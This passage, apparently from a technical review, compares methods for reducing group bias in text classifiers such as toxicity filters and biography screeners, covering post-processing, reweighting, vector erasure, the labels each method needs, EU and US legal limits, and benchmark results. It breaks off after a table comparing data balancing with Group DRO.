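Baldini and colleagues also trained each model several times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training texts and the starting parameters of the last layers. Accuracy barely changed, but the equalized-odds gap varied by up to 0.05 on Civil Comments and by 0.15 or more for some models on HateXplain. For the large version of DeBERTa, the gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on benign texts, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Model size explained little of the variation.

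Training a classifier with a different random seed can, by chance, reduce the gap between groups as much as a bias-reduction method does. Comparing the same trained model before and after post-processing avoids this problem, but an engineer who retrains the model has to measure the gaps again and probably choose new thresholds.

### Working without the group label

Group thresholds require the group label of every new text, but websites rarely know an author's dialect or race, and the law may restrict using this information. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 post-processing methods or variants, seven of which need the label at the time of use. It counts the Fair Score Transformer among the five that don't.

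LinearPost, a method by Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, replaces the label with a prediction. For demographic parity, it flags a text *x* if

P(toxic | x) ≥ Σ_a P(group a | x) t_a

where t_a is the threshold for group a. Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for one dialect and 0.5 for another, and a tweet has a 60% chance of being in the first. Its threshold is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. Equalized odds depends on the true label as well, so for that goal the method needs the probability of each combination of group and label.

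The engineer first trains an ordinary model to predict these probabilities. The engineer then solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the adjustments that give the fewest expected errors while keeping the gap below a chosen tolerance, α. This second step needs texts but no labels, because it uses the predictions instead.

The group predictions have to be calibrated, even among tweets with the same toxicity score, but they don't have to be very accurate. Xian and Zhao prove that with calibrated predictions and enough data, the method can achieve exact fairness. In their experiments, calibrating the predictions often improved fairness or accuracy.

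With BERT on *Bias in Bios*, LinearPost reached smaller gaps than adversarial training could. For 28 occupations and two genders, full equalized odds adds 3,136 constraints to the linear program, while equal true positive rates (TPRs) need only 112. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* enforces only equal TPRs on the biographies because this requires fewer constraints and because the TPR gaps account for most of the unfairness there.

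LinearPost adds a little random noise to break ties, so two people with identical texts can occasionally get different decisions. An engineer can avoid this by leaving out the noise and accepting only approximate fairness. The adjustments also suit only the threshold for which the engineer calculated them, so a website that later decides to flag fewer comments has to repeat the calculation.

### Adding a correction to the scores

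Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, train a small second model, T, whose output they add to the base classifier's raw score:

f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x)

If a harmless comment has a raw score of 0.5, its predicted probability of being toxic is 62%. Adding a correction of −1.2 to the score lowers this probability to 33%. The correction model takes the text, or a vector that represents it, as input, so it can treat two comments with the same score differently. It does not need a group label when in use.

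Training minimises D(f_fair, f_base) + λ L_unfair. D measures how far the corrected predictions move from the original ones, and L_unfair can be almost any penalty from in-processing, such as MinDiff. Only the penalty needs group labels. For simple linear models, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this objective has the same solution as in-processing with the same penalty. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in their experiments the two approaches usually gave similar trade-off curves.

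Only the correction needs training, so trying many values of λ is quick. On census data, producing a trade-off curve took 12 minutes with the correction and 85 minutes with in-processing. The correction also did much better when few people in the data had group labels. With so few labels, in-processing tended to overfit the penalty, and stopping training early left the model poor at its main task. All of these tests used tabular data.

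*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* tests this approach on text, using a simple toxicity classifier trained on vectors from PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. On Civil Comments, the classifier's FPR was 2.24 times as high for comments about Muslims as for comments about Christians, and 1.71 times as high for comments about Jews. A correction trained with the MinDiff penalty brought the rates closer together without a severe loss of performance, but applying the penalty while training the classifier itself generally worked better.

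Di Gennaro and colleagues multiply the raw score by a correction factor instead of adding a correction to it. They learn the factor against an adversary trained to predict the group, and penalise factors far from 1 so that fewer decisions change. This could suit a company that has already checked its classifier's decisions carefully. On two tabular datasets, the method changed fewer decisions than other methods with similar accuracy and fairness.

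### Averaging over both groups

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a simpler method for models that take the group as an input. They run the model once for each group and average the two scores:

f_fair(x) = ½ [f(x, group 0) + f(x, group 1)]

The result does not depend on the person's actual group, so the method doesn't need to know it. On three tabular datasets, averaging reduced the gap in positive decisions by up to 38% and the average gap in error rates by up to 45%. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

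Arévalo and Oliva also prove that averaging achieves perfect demographic parity under certain assumptions. The best reduction in their data was 38%, so those assumptions did not hold there. Averaging removes the direct effect of the group input but not the effect of other information that differs between groups.

Most text classifiers have no separate input for the group, so an engineer would have to average the scores of a counterfactual pair. If "My gay neighbour fixed our fence" scored 0.7 and the version with "straight" scored 0.1, both would get 0.4. Averaging would bring back the problems of identity swapping and help little with dialect.

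### What group-blindness costs

A group-blind method has to infer the group from the text, and a weak guess makes it hard to treat groups differently enough to equalise their error rates. Suppose a calibrated predictor gives half of all tweets a 60% chance of being in the first of two dialects and the other half a 40% chance. Each half's threshold is an average of the two dialects' thresholds, weighted by these probabilities. If the dialects' thresholds are 0.2 apart, the thresholds for the two halves are only 0.04 apart. Because both halves contain tweets in both dialects, the average thresholds actually applied to each dialect differ by only 0.008. A larger difference requires much more extreme thresholds, which also change many decisions for tweets in the dialect they weren't meant for.

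Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, analyse this cost mathematically. The most accurate classifier that keeps the gap within α gives a positive decision when

2η(x) − 1 > λφ(x)

Here η(x) is the probability that the true label is positive. Without the right-hand side, the rule is to flag a text when this probability exceeds one half. The function φ(x) depends on how strongly the text indicates one group, and λ determines how much the fairness requirement changes the rule.

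For equal opportunity with two groups, λ never exceeds 1 in size if the classifier knows the group, however small the permitted gap α. If it doesn't know the group, λ can grow in proportion to 1/α, so halving the permitted gap can double the shift. The classifier then becomes very sensitive to errors in its guesses about the group. If α is too small for the amount of data, sometimes no method can guarantee fairness and still come close to the accuracy of the best fair classifier.

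These are worst-case results, and how much is lost depends on how clearly a text reveals the group. The loss should be small when a group is defined by being mentioned in a comment, because the comment contains the words that identify it. Elazar and Goldberg's modest success in recovering dialect suggests that it is harder to infer from a short tweet.

A firm guarantee on the gap also increases the error rate. Most methods keep the gap near α on average, so it can be much larger for a particular trained model. To guard against this, Hou and Zhang leave a safety margin that depends on the sample size. In a group-blind simulation with α at 0.08, their method kept the gap below about 0.09 in 95% of runs, while the corresponding bounds for two earlier methods were 0.16 and 0.20. Its average error rate was 31%, compared with 27% or 28% for the others.

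### Erasing group information from the vectors

Some methods change the vectors inside a trained model instead of its scores. One is iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Han and colleagues compared with adversarial training. It finds the direction *w* that a linear classifier uses to predict the group and removes it from every vector *v*:

v_new = v − (w · v)w

where *w* has length 1. For example, if *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *v* is (2, 1), then w · v is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along *w*, so that classifier can no longer use it to tell the groups apart. Another linear classifier may find a different direction, so the method repeats the process.

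Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does this in a single calculation. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) explains that LEACE first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the part correlated with the group and reverses the rescaling. The aim is to stop linear classifiers from predicting the group while changing the vectors as little as possible. Both methods need group labels to find what to remove, but not when the classifier is in use.

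Kuzmin and colleagues count erasure as post-processing because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Baldini and colleagues excluded such methods because they involve retraining later layers, a step that Kuzmin and colleagues skip. But their approach still requires access to the vectors, which a commercial service that returns only scores does not provide.

Skipping the retraining can do a lot of damage, because the later layers receive vectors unlike those they learned from. Kuzmin and colleagues therefore use the erased version for only some predictions. For each text, they calculate the class probabilities with and without erasure and measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

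B = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / p̂_c)

where p_c is the original probability of class c and p̂_c is its probability after erasure. If erasure changes the probabilities of two classes from 80% and 20% to 50% each, B is 0.19. If it changes them only to 75% and 25%, B is 0.007. When B is above a threshold chosen on separate validation data, the classifier uses the new prediction. Otherwise it keeps the original.

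The researchers compared this rule with a more common one that selects the model's least certain predictions. They used Moji and a version of *Bias in Bios* with only two occupations, and applied LEACE at every layer after the encoder. The table gives results for the balanced version of each dataset. The fairness score is based on equal opportunity, and 100 is ideal.

| Predictions that use erasure | Moji: fairness | Moji: accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: accuracy |
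|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 69.5 | 71.9% | 89.7 | 92.4% |
| All | 77.6 | 73.0% | 74.8 | 63.8% |
| The least certain | 77.0 | 74.0% | 96.6 | 91.9% |
| Those that erasure changes most | 87.5 | 73.7% | 97.5 | 90.6% |

Erasing gender from every biography made the classifier less accurate and less fair. Gender and occupation are closely linked in the training data, so the erasure probably removed much of the information the model used to recognise occupations. Erasing gender only for selected predictions avoided most of this damage. On the tweets, selecting predictions by the size of the change worked much better than selecting them by uncertainty, since a model can be confident in a prediction that relies on dialect. On the biographies, the two rules worked about equally well.

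Fairness gains come with a larger loss of accuracy on skewed data. In the version of Moji where dialect and mood are linked, selecting the predictions that changed most raised the fairness score from 61.8 to 77.2 but lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 71.8%. Dialect helps predict the label in such data, so a classifier that relies on it less makes more mistakes.

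## What labels, text resources and access does each approach need?

People often assume that changing the data requires suitable texts and group labels, while changing the model works with any architecture. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about bias against authors. In their example, a sentiment classifier rates a cheerful message positive when it contains "yes" and "going", but negative when it contains "yup" and "goin". Neither version mentions a group, so an engineer has no identity term to swap. Collecting new texts from authors in different groups is also expensive.

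Liu and colleagues add a layer that gives each word a weight, and train it against an adversary that predicts the group of each text's author from the weighted words. They call the method model-agnostic because engineers can add it to any deep text classifier. The method doesn't need word lists, but it does need group labels to train the adversary.

The table shows what the main methods need. A tuning set is a separate sample that engineers use to choose settings or thresholds. "Optional" means that the method works without group labels at that stage, but these labels help engineers choose the fairest version.

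| Method | Group labels: training texts | Group labels: tuning set | Group labels: at use | Word list or other text | Original training data | Access to parameters or vectors | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-processing** | | | | | | | |
| Weighting or sampling by group | Yes | Optional | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Masking identity terms | No | Optional | No | Word list, also at use | Yes | No | Yes |
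| Identity swapping | No | Optional | No | Word list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding benign text | No | Optional | No | Word list and new text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Upweighting a first model's errors | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, two runs |
| **In-processing** | | | | | | | |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MinDiff | For some texts | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
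| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty on identity words | No | Yes | No | Word list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BLIND | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Post-processing** | | | | | | | |
| A threshold for each group | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| LinearPost | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only a group predictor |
| Learned score correction | No | For some texts | No | No | No | No | Only the correction |
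| Averaging a counterfactual pair | No | No | No | Word list, at use | No | No | No |
| Erasing group information | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Whichever method they choose, engineers need group labels for some test texts, because they cannot calculate the gap in error rates between groups without them. A test with counterfactual pairs needs only a word list, but it measures changes in scores rather than errors.

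### Where the claim holds

Methods that edit words depend on the language and the kind of text. The Dutch researchers had to choose different groups and deal with different grammar, and word swaps that worked for gender mostly failed for religion. Görge and colleagues note that measures of dataset imbalance based on word frequencies or word vectors also need a word list for each sensitive attribute. An engineer working in a new language therefore needs new lists both to find the bias and to correct it.

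A penalty in the loss carries over more easily. Shen and colleagues' *fairlib* lets users choose the encoder and the bias-reduction method separately, so the same methods work with thousands of pre-trained models, including ones for images and audio.

### Where the claim fails

To add a dataset to *fairlib*, an engineer has to supply the texts, their correct labels and their group labels. The library's four pre-processing methods use the group labels to balance the data, and its adversarial methods use them to train the adversary. The engineer therefore has to collect much the same labels whether they change the data or the training. None of these methods needs a word list.

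Some in-processing methods also need word lists. The penalty on identity words uses one, as does the penalty on score differences within counterfactual pairs. These methods would need new lists for Dutch and would not help much with dialect.

The same edited data can train any kind of model, including BERT, a word-counting classifier or a random forest. Adversarial training and MinDiff in their usual forms need a model that learns from gradients, which rules out an ordinary random forest. Engineers also can't change the loss of a closed model whose owner provides only its outputs.

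### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) reviews 83 publications and sorts 12 strategies into four groups. It classifies text-oriented strategies as model-agnostic and model-oriented ones as model-specific. It also lists six strategies that engineers can use without knowing protected attributes, such as age, skin colour or religion.

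| Group of strategies | Usable without protected attributes | Require protected attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Text-oriented | Changing words, counterfactuals, synthetic data | – |
| Sample-oriented | Reweighting | Sampling, changing annotations |
| Model-oriented | – | Changing the optimisation, adversarial training, combining several models, changing predictions |
| Based on information about the system | Explaining decisions, adding external information | – |

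The disagreement comes mostly from the word "agnostic". Fillies and colleagues use it for methods that don't depend on the underlying model, while Liu and colleagues use it for a method that engineers can build into many different models. MinDiff is agnostic only in the second sense, because its formula suits many networks but engineers have to change how each one learns. Edited data is agnostic in both senses.

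In *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) treat pre-processing as model-agnostic by definition, and most post-processing as model-agnostic too. In-processing methods can be model-agnostic or specific to one type of model. They add that a training method designed for one type of model may work better than one that has to suit them all. An engineer comparing methods should ask whether each method will still work with a different encoder and whether it works without access to the model.

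The list of six strategies is a useful first guide, but the methods within each strategy have different needs. The taxonomy counts reweighting as usable without protected attributes, although the Kamiran and Calders weights require a group label for every training text. It also marks changes to the optimisation as requiring protected attributes, but the penalty on identity words needs only a word list. Text-oriented strategies avoid group labels partly because searching comments for listed words, such as "gay", in effect gives the matching comments a rough group label.

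A method that works for two groups, such as men and women, may not handle several religions, or gender and religion together. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard information sheet for bias-reduction methods that includes which combinations of sensitive attributes each method can handle. The sheet also has a category called "intra-processing" for methods that adjust a trained model during use without further training. Erasing group information from the vectors, which researchers have classified in different ways, would fit this category.

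### Upweighting the first model's errors

Some methods find the texts that the classifier handles badly, whatever group they belong to. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a simple one, JTT. The engineer trains a model in the ordinary way, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training texts that the first got wrong. Each of those texts gets the same weight, λ_up, and every other text gets a weight of 1. The first model must still make some errors on its training data, or there will be no texts to upweight.

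Suppose the website in the earlier example uses this method with λ_up = 5, and its first model makes the same errors on the training comments as in the original table.

| Comments | Number | Errors | Average weight in the second run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign, group mentioned | 700 | 140 | 1.8 |
| Benign, no identity | 9,000 | 450 | 1.2 |
| Toxic, group mentioned | 300 | 45 | 1.6 |
| Toxic, no identity | 1,000 | 200 | 1.8 |

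Benign comments that mention the group gain more weight than other benign comments, although the engineer never identified which comments mention it. Weighting changes the toxic share from 30% to 28% among comments that mention the group and from 10% to 14% among the others, so it weakens the association between mentions and toxicity without removing it. Most of the extra weight goes to comments that don't mention the group, because they account for 650 of the 835 errors.

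JTT benefits from upweighting the texts that its first model misclassifies, both those that contradict a misleading pattern, such as benign comments that mention a group, and those that follow it. In *Just Train Twice*, removing either kind from the upweighted set significantly reduced worst-group accuracy. Upweighting every text that contradicted the pattern, which requires group labels, worked better than ordinary training but worse than JTT.

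JTT still needs group labels on a tuning set to choose the model with the best worst-group accuracy. It also gives extra weight to texts that annotators labelled wrongly. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) proposes removing statistical outliers from the error set before the second run. This could remove some wrongly labelled texts, but it could also remove texts from rare groups, which can look like outliers.

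Further correction can substantially improve models trained by JTT. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) further corrected such models and raised their worst-group accuracy by 14.8% on Civil Comments and by 3.4% on a dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Learning which texts to upweight

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, let a second model choose the weights during training. This adversary sees each example's features and correct label, but not its group. The objective is

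minimise over θ, maximise over φ: Σ w_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ℓᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, φ for the adversary's and ℓᵢ for the loss on example i. The adversary moves weight towards the kinds of examples that the classifier handles badly, and the classifier then has to improve on them. Unlike the adversary in adversarial training, this one does not try to predict the group. Lahoti and colleagues report notable improvements in AUC for the worst-served groups on several datasets. The method depends on the features and labels revealing where those groups are.

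It also shares JTT's weakness with mislabelled examples, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*. They address this by linking each example to others that would change the model in a similar way. To find these neighbours, they multiply each example's last-layer vector by the size of the model's error and look for the most similar results. Each example's weight then depends on its neighbours' weights, so a single mislabelled example is less likely to get a very large weight. On three public datasets, this improved fairness and accuracy compared with five other methods.

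### Downweighting predictable texts

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, use a different signal. They train a "success detector" alongside the classifier. From the encoder's vector for a text, it predicts whether the classifier will label that text correctly, without being told what the task is. If this is easy to predict, they assume that the classifier is relying on a simple shortcut, and they reduce the text's weight to

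w = (1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened and γ (gamma) sets the strength. With γ = 2, a text has a weight of 0.01 if p is 0.9 and 0.16 if p is 0.6. When γ is 0, every text keeps its full weight.

BLIND and JTT can weight the same text in opposite ways. Suppose a classifier predictably mistakes happy tweets in one dialect for sad ones. JTT gives those tweets more weight because the classifier gets them wrong, while BLIND gives them less because the error is easy to predict. Orgad and Belinkov also tried reducing the weight only when the classifier was right, but this was less effective.

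BLIND needs no group labels for tuning either. Orgad and Belinkov chose the strongest settings that kept accuracy above 95% of the best they achieved. They tested the method on tweets labelled by dialect and on *Bias in Bios*, and compared it with a version in which the detector predicts the group instead of the classifier's success. The table gives results for BERT, with TPR gaps in percentage points.

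| Method | Information about groups | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: TPR gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: TPR gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 77.9% | 26.7 | 86.4% | 13.6 |
| BLIND | None | 76.1% | 24.0 | 82.6% | 13.7 |
| JTT | Labels to break ties between models | 76.7% | 19.4 | 84.6% | 13.6 |
| Group detector | Labels for all training texts | 76.2% | 12.4 | 83.4% | 12.2 |
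| Removing gendered words | Word list | – | – | 86.3% | 12.3 |

Group labels made a large difference on the tweets. The group detector reduced the gap by 14.3 points and BLIND by only 2.7, with almost the same accuracy. On the biographies, BLIND lost nearly four points of accuracy without narrowing the TPR gap, although it weakened the link between an occupation's gap and its share of women. Removing names and gendered words, such as "she" and "Mrs.", narrowed the gap about as much as the group detector did and hardly affected accuracy. A good word list can therefore be more useful than a group label for every text, at least for gender in English biographies.

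Orgad and Belinkov also ran a control in which the detector learned random labels. On the tweets, with the newer model DeBERTa, BLIND reduced the TPR gap from 27.0 to 24.3 points, while the control reduced it to 25.3. More than half of BLIND's improvement may therefore be unrelated to finding shortcuts. BLIND did better than the control on their other fairness measures.

### When the group label is a guess

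Engineers who lack group labels can infer them automatically, for instance by estimating a tweet's dialect or clustering similar examples. Luo and colleagues warn that such clusters may not match the real groups well. Even standard research datasets use stand-ins for group labels, such as pronouns for gender in *Bias in Bios*.

Errors in group labels can make a gap between groups look much smaller than it is, especially when one group is small. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 harmless tweets are in one dialect, and a program identifies the dialect correctly for 80% of the tweets in each group. It labels 2,600 tweets as being in the dialect, but only 800 of them (31%) are. Suppose also that the toxicity classifier wrongly flags 20% of the tweets in the dialect and 5% of the others.

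| | In the dialect | Other tweets | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True false positive rate | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| False positive rate using the inferred labels | 9.6% | 5.4% | 4.2 |

An engineer who sees a gap of four points may decide it needs no correction. One who reduces the measured gap to two points would still leave a true gap of about seven. These figures assume that the program's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If both respond to the same few words, the program will mostly find the tweets that the classifier is most likely to flag, and the measured gap could be larger than the true one.

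Wrong dialect labels bring the weights used in pre-processing too close to 1, so they correct too little. In in-processing, an adversary learns to predict the program's guesses, which may depend on a few obvious words. In post-processing with separate thresholds, the website would apply the dialect's threshold to 1,800 tweets that are not in the dialect and fail to apply it to 200 that are. LinearPost uses calibrated probabilities, which avoid treating every guess as certain. Engineers can also check a small sample by hand to estimate how often the program is wrong, then use that estimate to correct the measured gap.

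### Labels about people and labels about comments

Labels for whether a comment mentions Muslims are much easier to obtain than labels for whether a Muslim wrote it. Crowd workers can find mentions by reading the comment, but to learn an author's religion, a website's operator would have to ask the author, search their profile or guess.

The distinction also matters under data protection law, which applies to information about identifiable people. A record that a comment mentions Muslims usually describes only the comment, while a record of its author's religion is sensitive personal data. But a comment such as "I am a gay man" both mentions a group and reveals something about its author, so the line is not always clear.

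### European rules on sensitive data

The EU gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health, as the National Law Review explains. The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a broader one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

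Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. A website with a comment filter can therefore rely on it even if the filter is not high-risk. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and using the data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting it. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

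- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
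- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition favours methods that need less personal information. A website that can find and correct a problem using labels for the groups a text mentions, or artificial counterfactual pairs, will struggle to justify recording each author's ethnicity. The deletion rule is easier to follow with methods that use group labels only in training or tuning, whereas a separate threshold for each group of authors would require the website to keep using sensitive data for as long as the classifier runs. Inferring ethnicity from dialect may not avoid the rules, since the inference is still information about a person's ethnicity.

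Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but does not require anyone to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Article 10 does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but the 2026 regulation postponed the requirement. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as tools that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety laws. Providers can already use sensitive data to prepare for this.

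### The US ban on separate cutoffs

American employment law restricts what an employer may do with test scores, even if it has accurate group labels. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, employers may not adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores for" different groups, or otherwise change the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies to choosing or referring people for jobs and promotions. Congress added this ban in 1991 to end "race norming", in which testers converted applicants' scores into rankings within their own racial groups.

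If a classifier that screens biographies counts as an employment-related test, an employer cannot lower the threshold for women to equalise the true positive rates. The same ban would apply to randomly changing some decisions according to sex. A correction that does not use an applicant's sex is harder to assess, because the engineer may still have designed it to change the results for women. The ban does not mention training data or loss functions, so pre-processing and in-processing do not conflict with its wording as directly. However, another part of the section forbids employers to let race or sex be a motivating factor in any employment practice, so these methods may still be unlawful.

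If a screening practice puts one group at a disadvantage, the employer may also have to show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can be liable for refusing to adopt a suitable alternative. A retrained classifier with smaller gaps between groups and one threshold for everyone might be such an alternative. These rules apply only to employment, so they do not prevent a website from using separate thresholds for comments that mention different groups.

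## Which approach does best when they are tested side by side?

No approach has done best in every comparison. On text, balancing the training data has often done about as well as more complicated in-processing methods, and takes much less time. Setting a separate threshold for each group did best in the largest comparison, but that study used only tabular data. Which approach does best can also depend on how researchers weigh accuracy against fairness.

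### Weighing accuracy against fairness

A method that is both more accurate and fairer than another is clearly better on that test. More often, one method is more accurate and the other is fairer. In *fairlib*, Shen and colleagues offer three ways to compare such methods.

The fullest comparison uses trade-off curves. An engineer applies each method at many strengths, for example with many values of λ, and plots the accuracy and fairness of every model. The models that no other model from the same method beats on both measures form that method's trade-off curve. If one curve lies above another everywhere, its method is better whatever the engineer's priorities. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much accuracy the engineer is willing to lose.

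Constrained selection sets a minimum for either accuracy or fairness and compares methods on the other. Shen and colleagues used it to compare INLP, which erases group information from the vectors, with contrastive learning, an in-processing method that trains the encoder to produce similar vectors for texts with the same label and dissimilar ones for texts from the same group. On *Bias in Bios*, when accuracy had to be at least 70%, INLP was fairer, with a score of about 95 compared with about 89 for contrastive learning. When fairness had to be at least 96, contrastive learning was more accurate, at about 53% compared with 49%.

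The third way reduces both measures to a single number, the distance to an ideal classifier with 100% accuracy and a fairness score of 100:

distance = √[(100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²]

The fairness score is 100 minus the TPR gap in percentage points. On Moji, the base classifier has an accuracy of 72.30% and a fairness score of 61.19, which are 27.70 and 38.81 points short of 100. Its distance from a perfect score on both measures is therefore √(27.70² + 38.81²), or 47.68, which matches the published figure.

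A single number is convenient, but it implicitly weights accuracy against fairness. Squaring gives more weight to whichever measure is further from 100. For a classifier with 82% accuracy and a fairness score of 90, an extra point of accuracy shortens the distance about 1.8 times as much as an extra point of fairness, a ratio few websites would choose deliberately.

Han and colleagues use a version of the distance that first divides each score by the best one in the comparison, so a method's distance depends on which methods it is compared with. Their base classifier for *Bias in Bios* has the same accuracy and TPR gap in two comparisons, but its distance is 0.093 in one and 0.110 in the other.

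### The *fairlib* benchmark

In 2022, Shen and colleagues compared eight methods against a base classifier on the Moji tweets and *Bias in Bios*. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds, except for INLP, which they ran once.

| Method | Approach | Moji: accuracy | Moji: fairness | Moji: distance | Bios: accuracy | Bios: fairness | Bios: distance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
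| Base classifier | – | 72.3% | 61.2 | 47.7 | 82.3% | 85.1 | 23.2 |
| Balanced training | Pre-processing | 75.4% | 87.8 | 27.5 | 83.8% | 90.5 | 18.7 |
| One adversary | In-processing | 75.6% | 89.3 | 26.6 | 81.7% | 90.7 | 20.5 |
| Diverse adversaries | In-processing | 75.6% | 90.4 | 26.3 | 81.9% | 90.6 | 20.4 |
| Diverse adversaries given the true label | In-processing | 75.0% | 90.9 | 26.6 | 81.9% | 89.0 | 21.2 |
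| FairBatch | In-processing | 75.1% | 90.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 89.5 | 20.6 |
| Contrastive learning | In-processing | 75.7% | 87.8 | 27.2 | 82.1% | 84.3 | 23.9 |
| Loss-gap penalty | In-processing | 75.3% | 89.2 | 27.0 | 81.8% | 88.9 | 21.4 |
| INLP | Post-processing | 73.3% | 85.6 | 30.3 | 82.3% | 88.6 | 21.0 |

On the tweets, every method reduced the TPR gap by more than 60%. The pre-processing and in-processing methods had nearly the same accuracy, and their fairness scores differed by only about three points. Their trade-off curves were also similar up to a fairness score of about 90. Above that score, diverse adversaries that also received the true label did best.

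On the biographies, balanced training came closest to the ideal because it was the most accurate. Its fairness score was 0.2 points below that of a single adversary, less than either score varied between runs. Contrastive learning was slightly less fair than the base classifier.

The loss-gap penalty ranked seventh of the eight methods by distance on the biographies. But Shen and colleagues suggest, based on the trade-off curves, that it could be the best choice there because it reached much higher fairness than the others at similar accuracy. A table with one row per method can leave out the setting at which a method is most useful.

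INLP is the only post-processing method in this benchmark. Shen and colleagues ran it only once because its results after a given number of steps depend heavily on the random seed. They did not test separate thresholds, so their results are not evidence that post-processing in general does worse.

Balanced training was also much faster than diverse adversaries. On the tweets in Han and colleagues' experiments, the base classifier took 35 seconds to train. Balanced training took about 28 seconds, because some of its models trained on less data, while diverse adversaries took more than an hour. On the biographies, diverse adversaries took only 2.4 times as long as the base classifier.

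### Why accuracy rose on the tweets

Nearly every method made the classifier both fairer and more accurate on Moji because dialect is correlated with mood in the training tweets but not in the test tweets, which are balanced. A classifier that guessed mood from dialect alone would be right 80% of the time in training but only half the time in testing, so reducing the classifier's reliance on dialect also improves its test accuracy.

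Han and colleagues' earlier results for diverse adversaries allow an estimate of the size of this effect. Their base classifier was 71.6% accurate, with gaps of 31.8 points in the TPR and 48.4 in the FPR. If all four combinations of dialect and mood are equally common and both gaps follow the training skew, the base classifier was right on about 92% of the tweets that fit the skew and 52% of those that did not. The same calculation for diverse adversaries gives 83% and 66%.

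| Test tweets | Base classifier | Diverse adversaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced, as in the benchmark | 71.6% | 74.5% |
| Skewed like the training tweets (estimate) | 83.6% | 79.5% |

The fairer classifier would therefore lose about four points of accuracy on tweets with the original skew, instead of gaining three. Kuzmin and colleagues found a similar loss when they erased dialect information on a skewed version of Moji.

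Han and colleagues split the biographies at random, so the link between gender and occupation is roughly the same in the test set as in the training set. Gender therefore still helps predict occupation in testing, and one would expect fairer models to lose some accuracy. Most methods in *fairlib* did lose accuracy, but balanced training gained 1.6 points. In Han and colleagues' own experiments, balanced training lost 2.9 points of accuracy and narrowed the TPR gap by 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 in *fairlib*. The difference in accuracy may come from how the researchers tuned and selected their models, so the gain in *fairlib* is weak evidence that balancing improves accuracy in general.

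### Simple balancing against Group DRO

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether complicated methods do better than simply balancing the data. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and negation words are a misleading clue.

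| Method | Group labels in training | Civil Comments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | No | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| JTT | No | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Sampling classes equally | No | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Down-sampling the larger classes | No | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Sampling groups equally | Yes | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Down-sampling the larger groups | Yes | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% | 78.0% |

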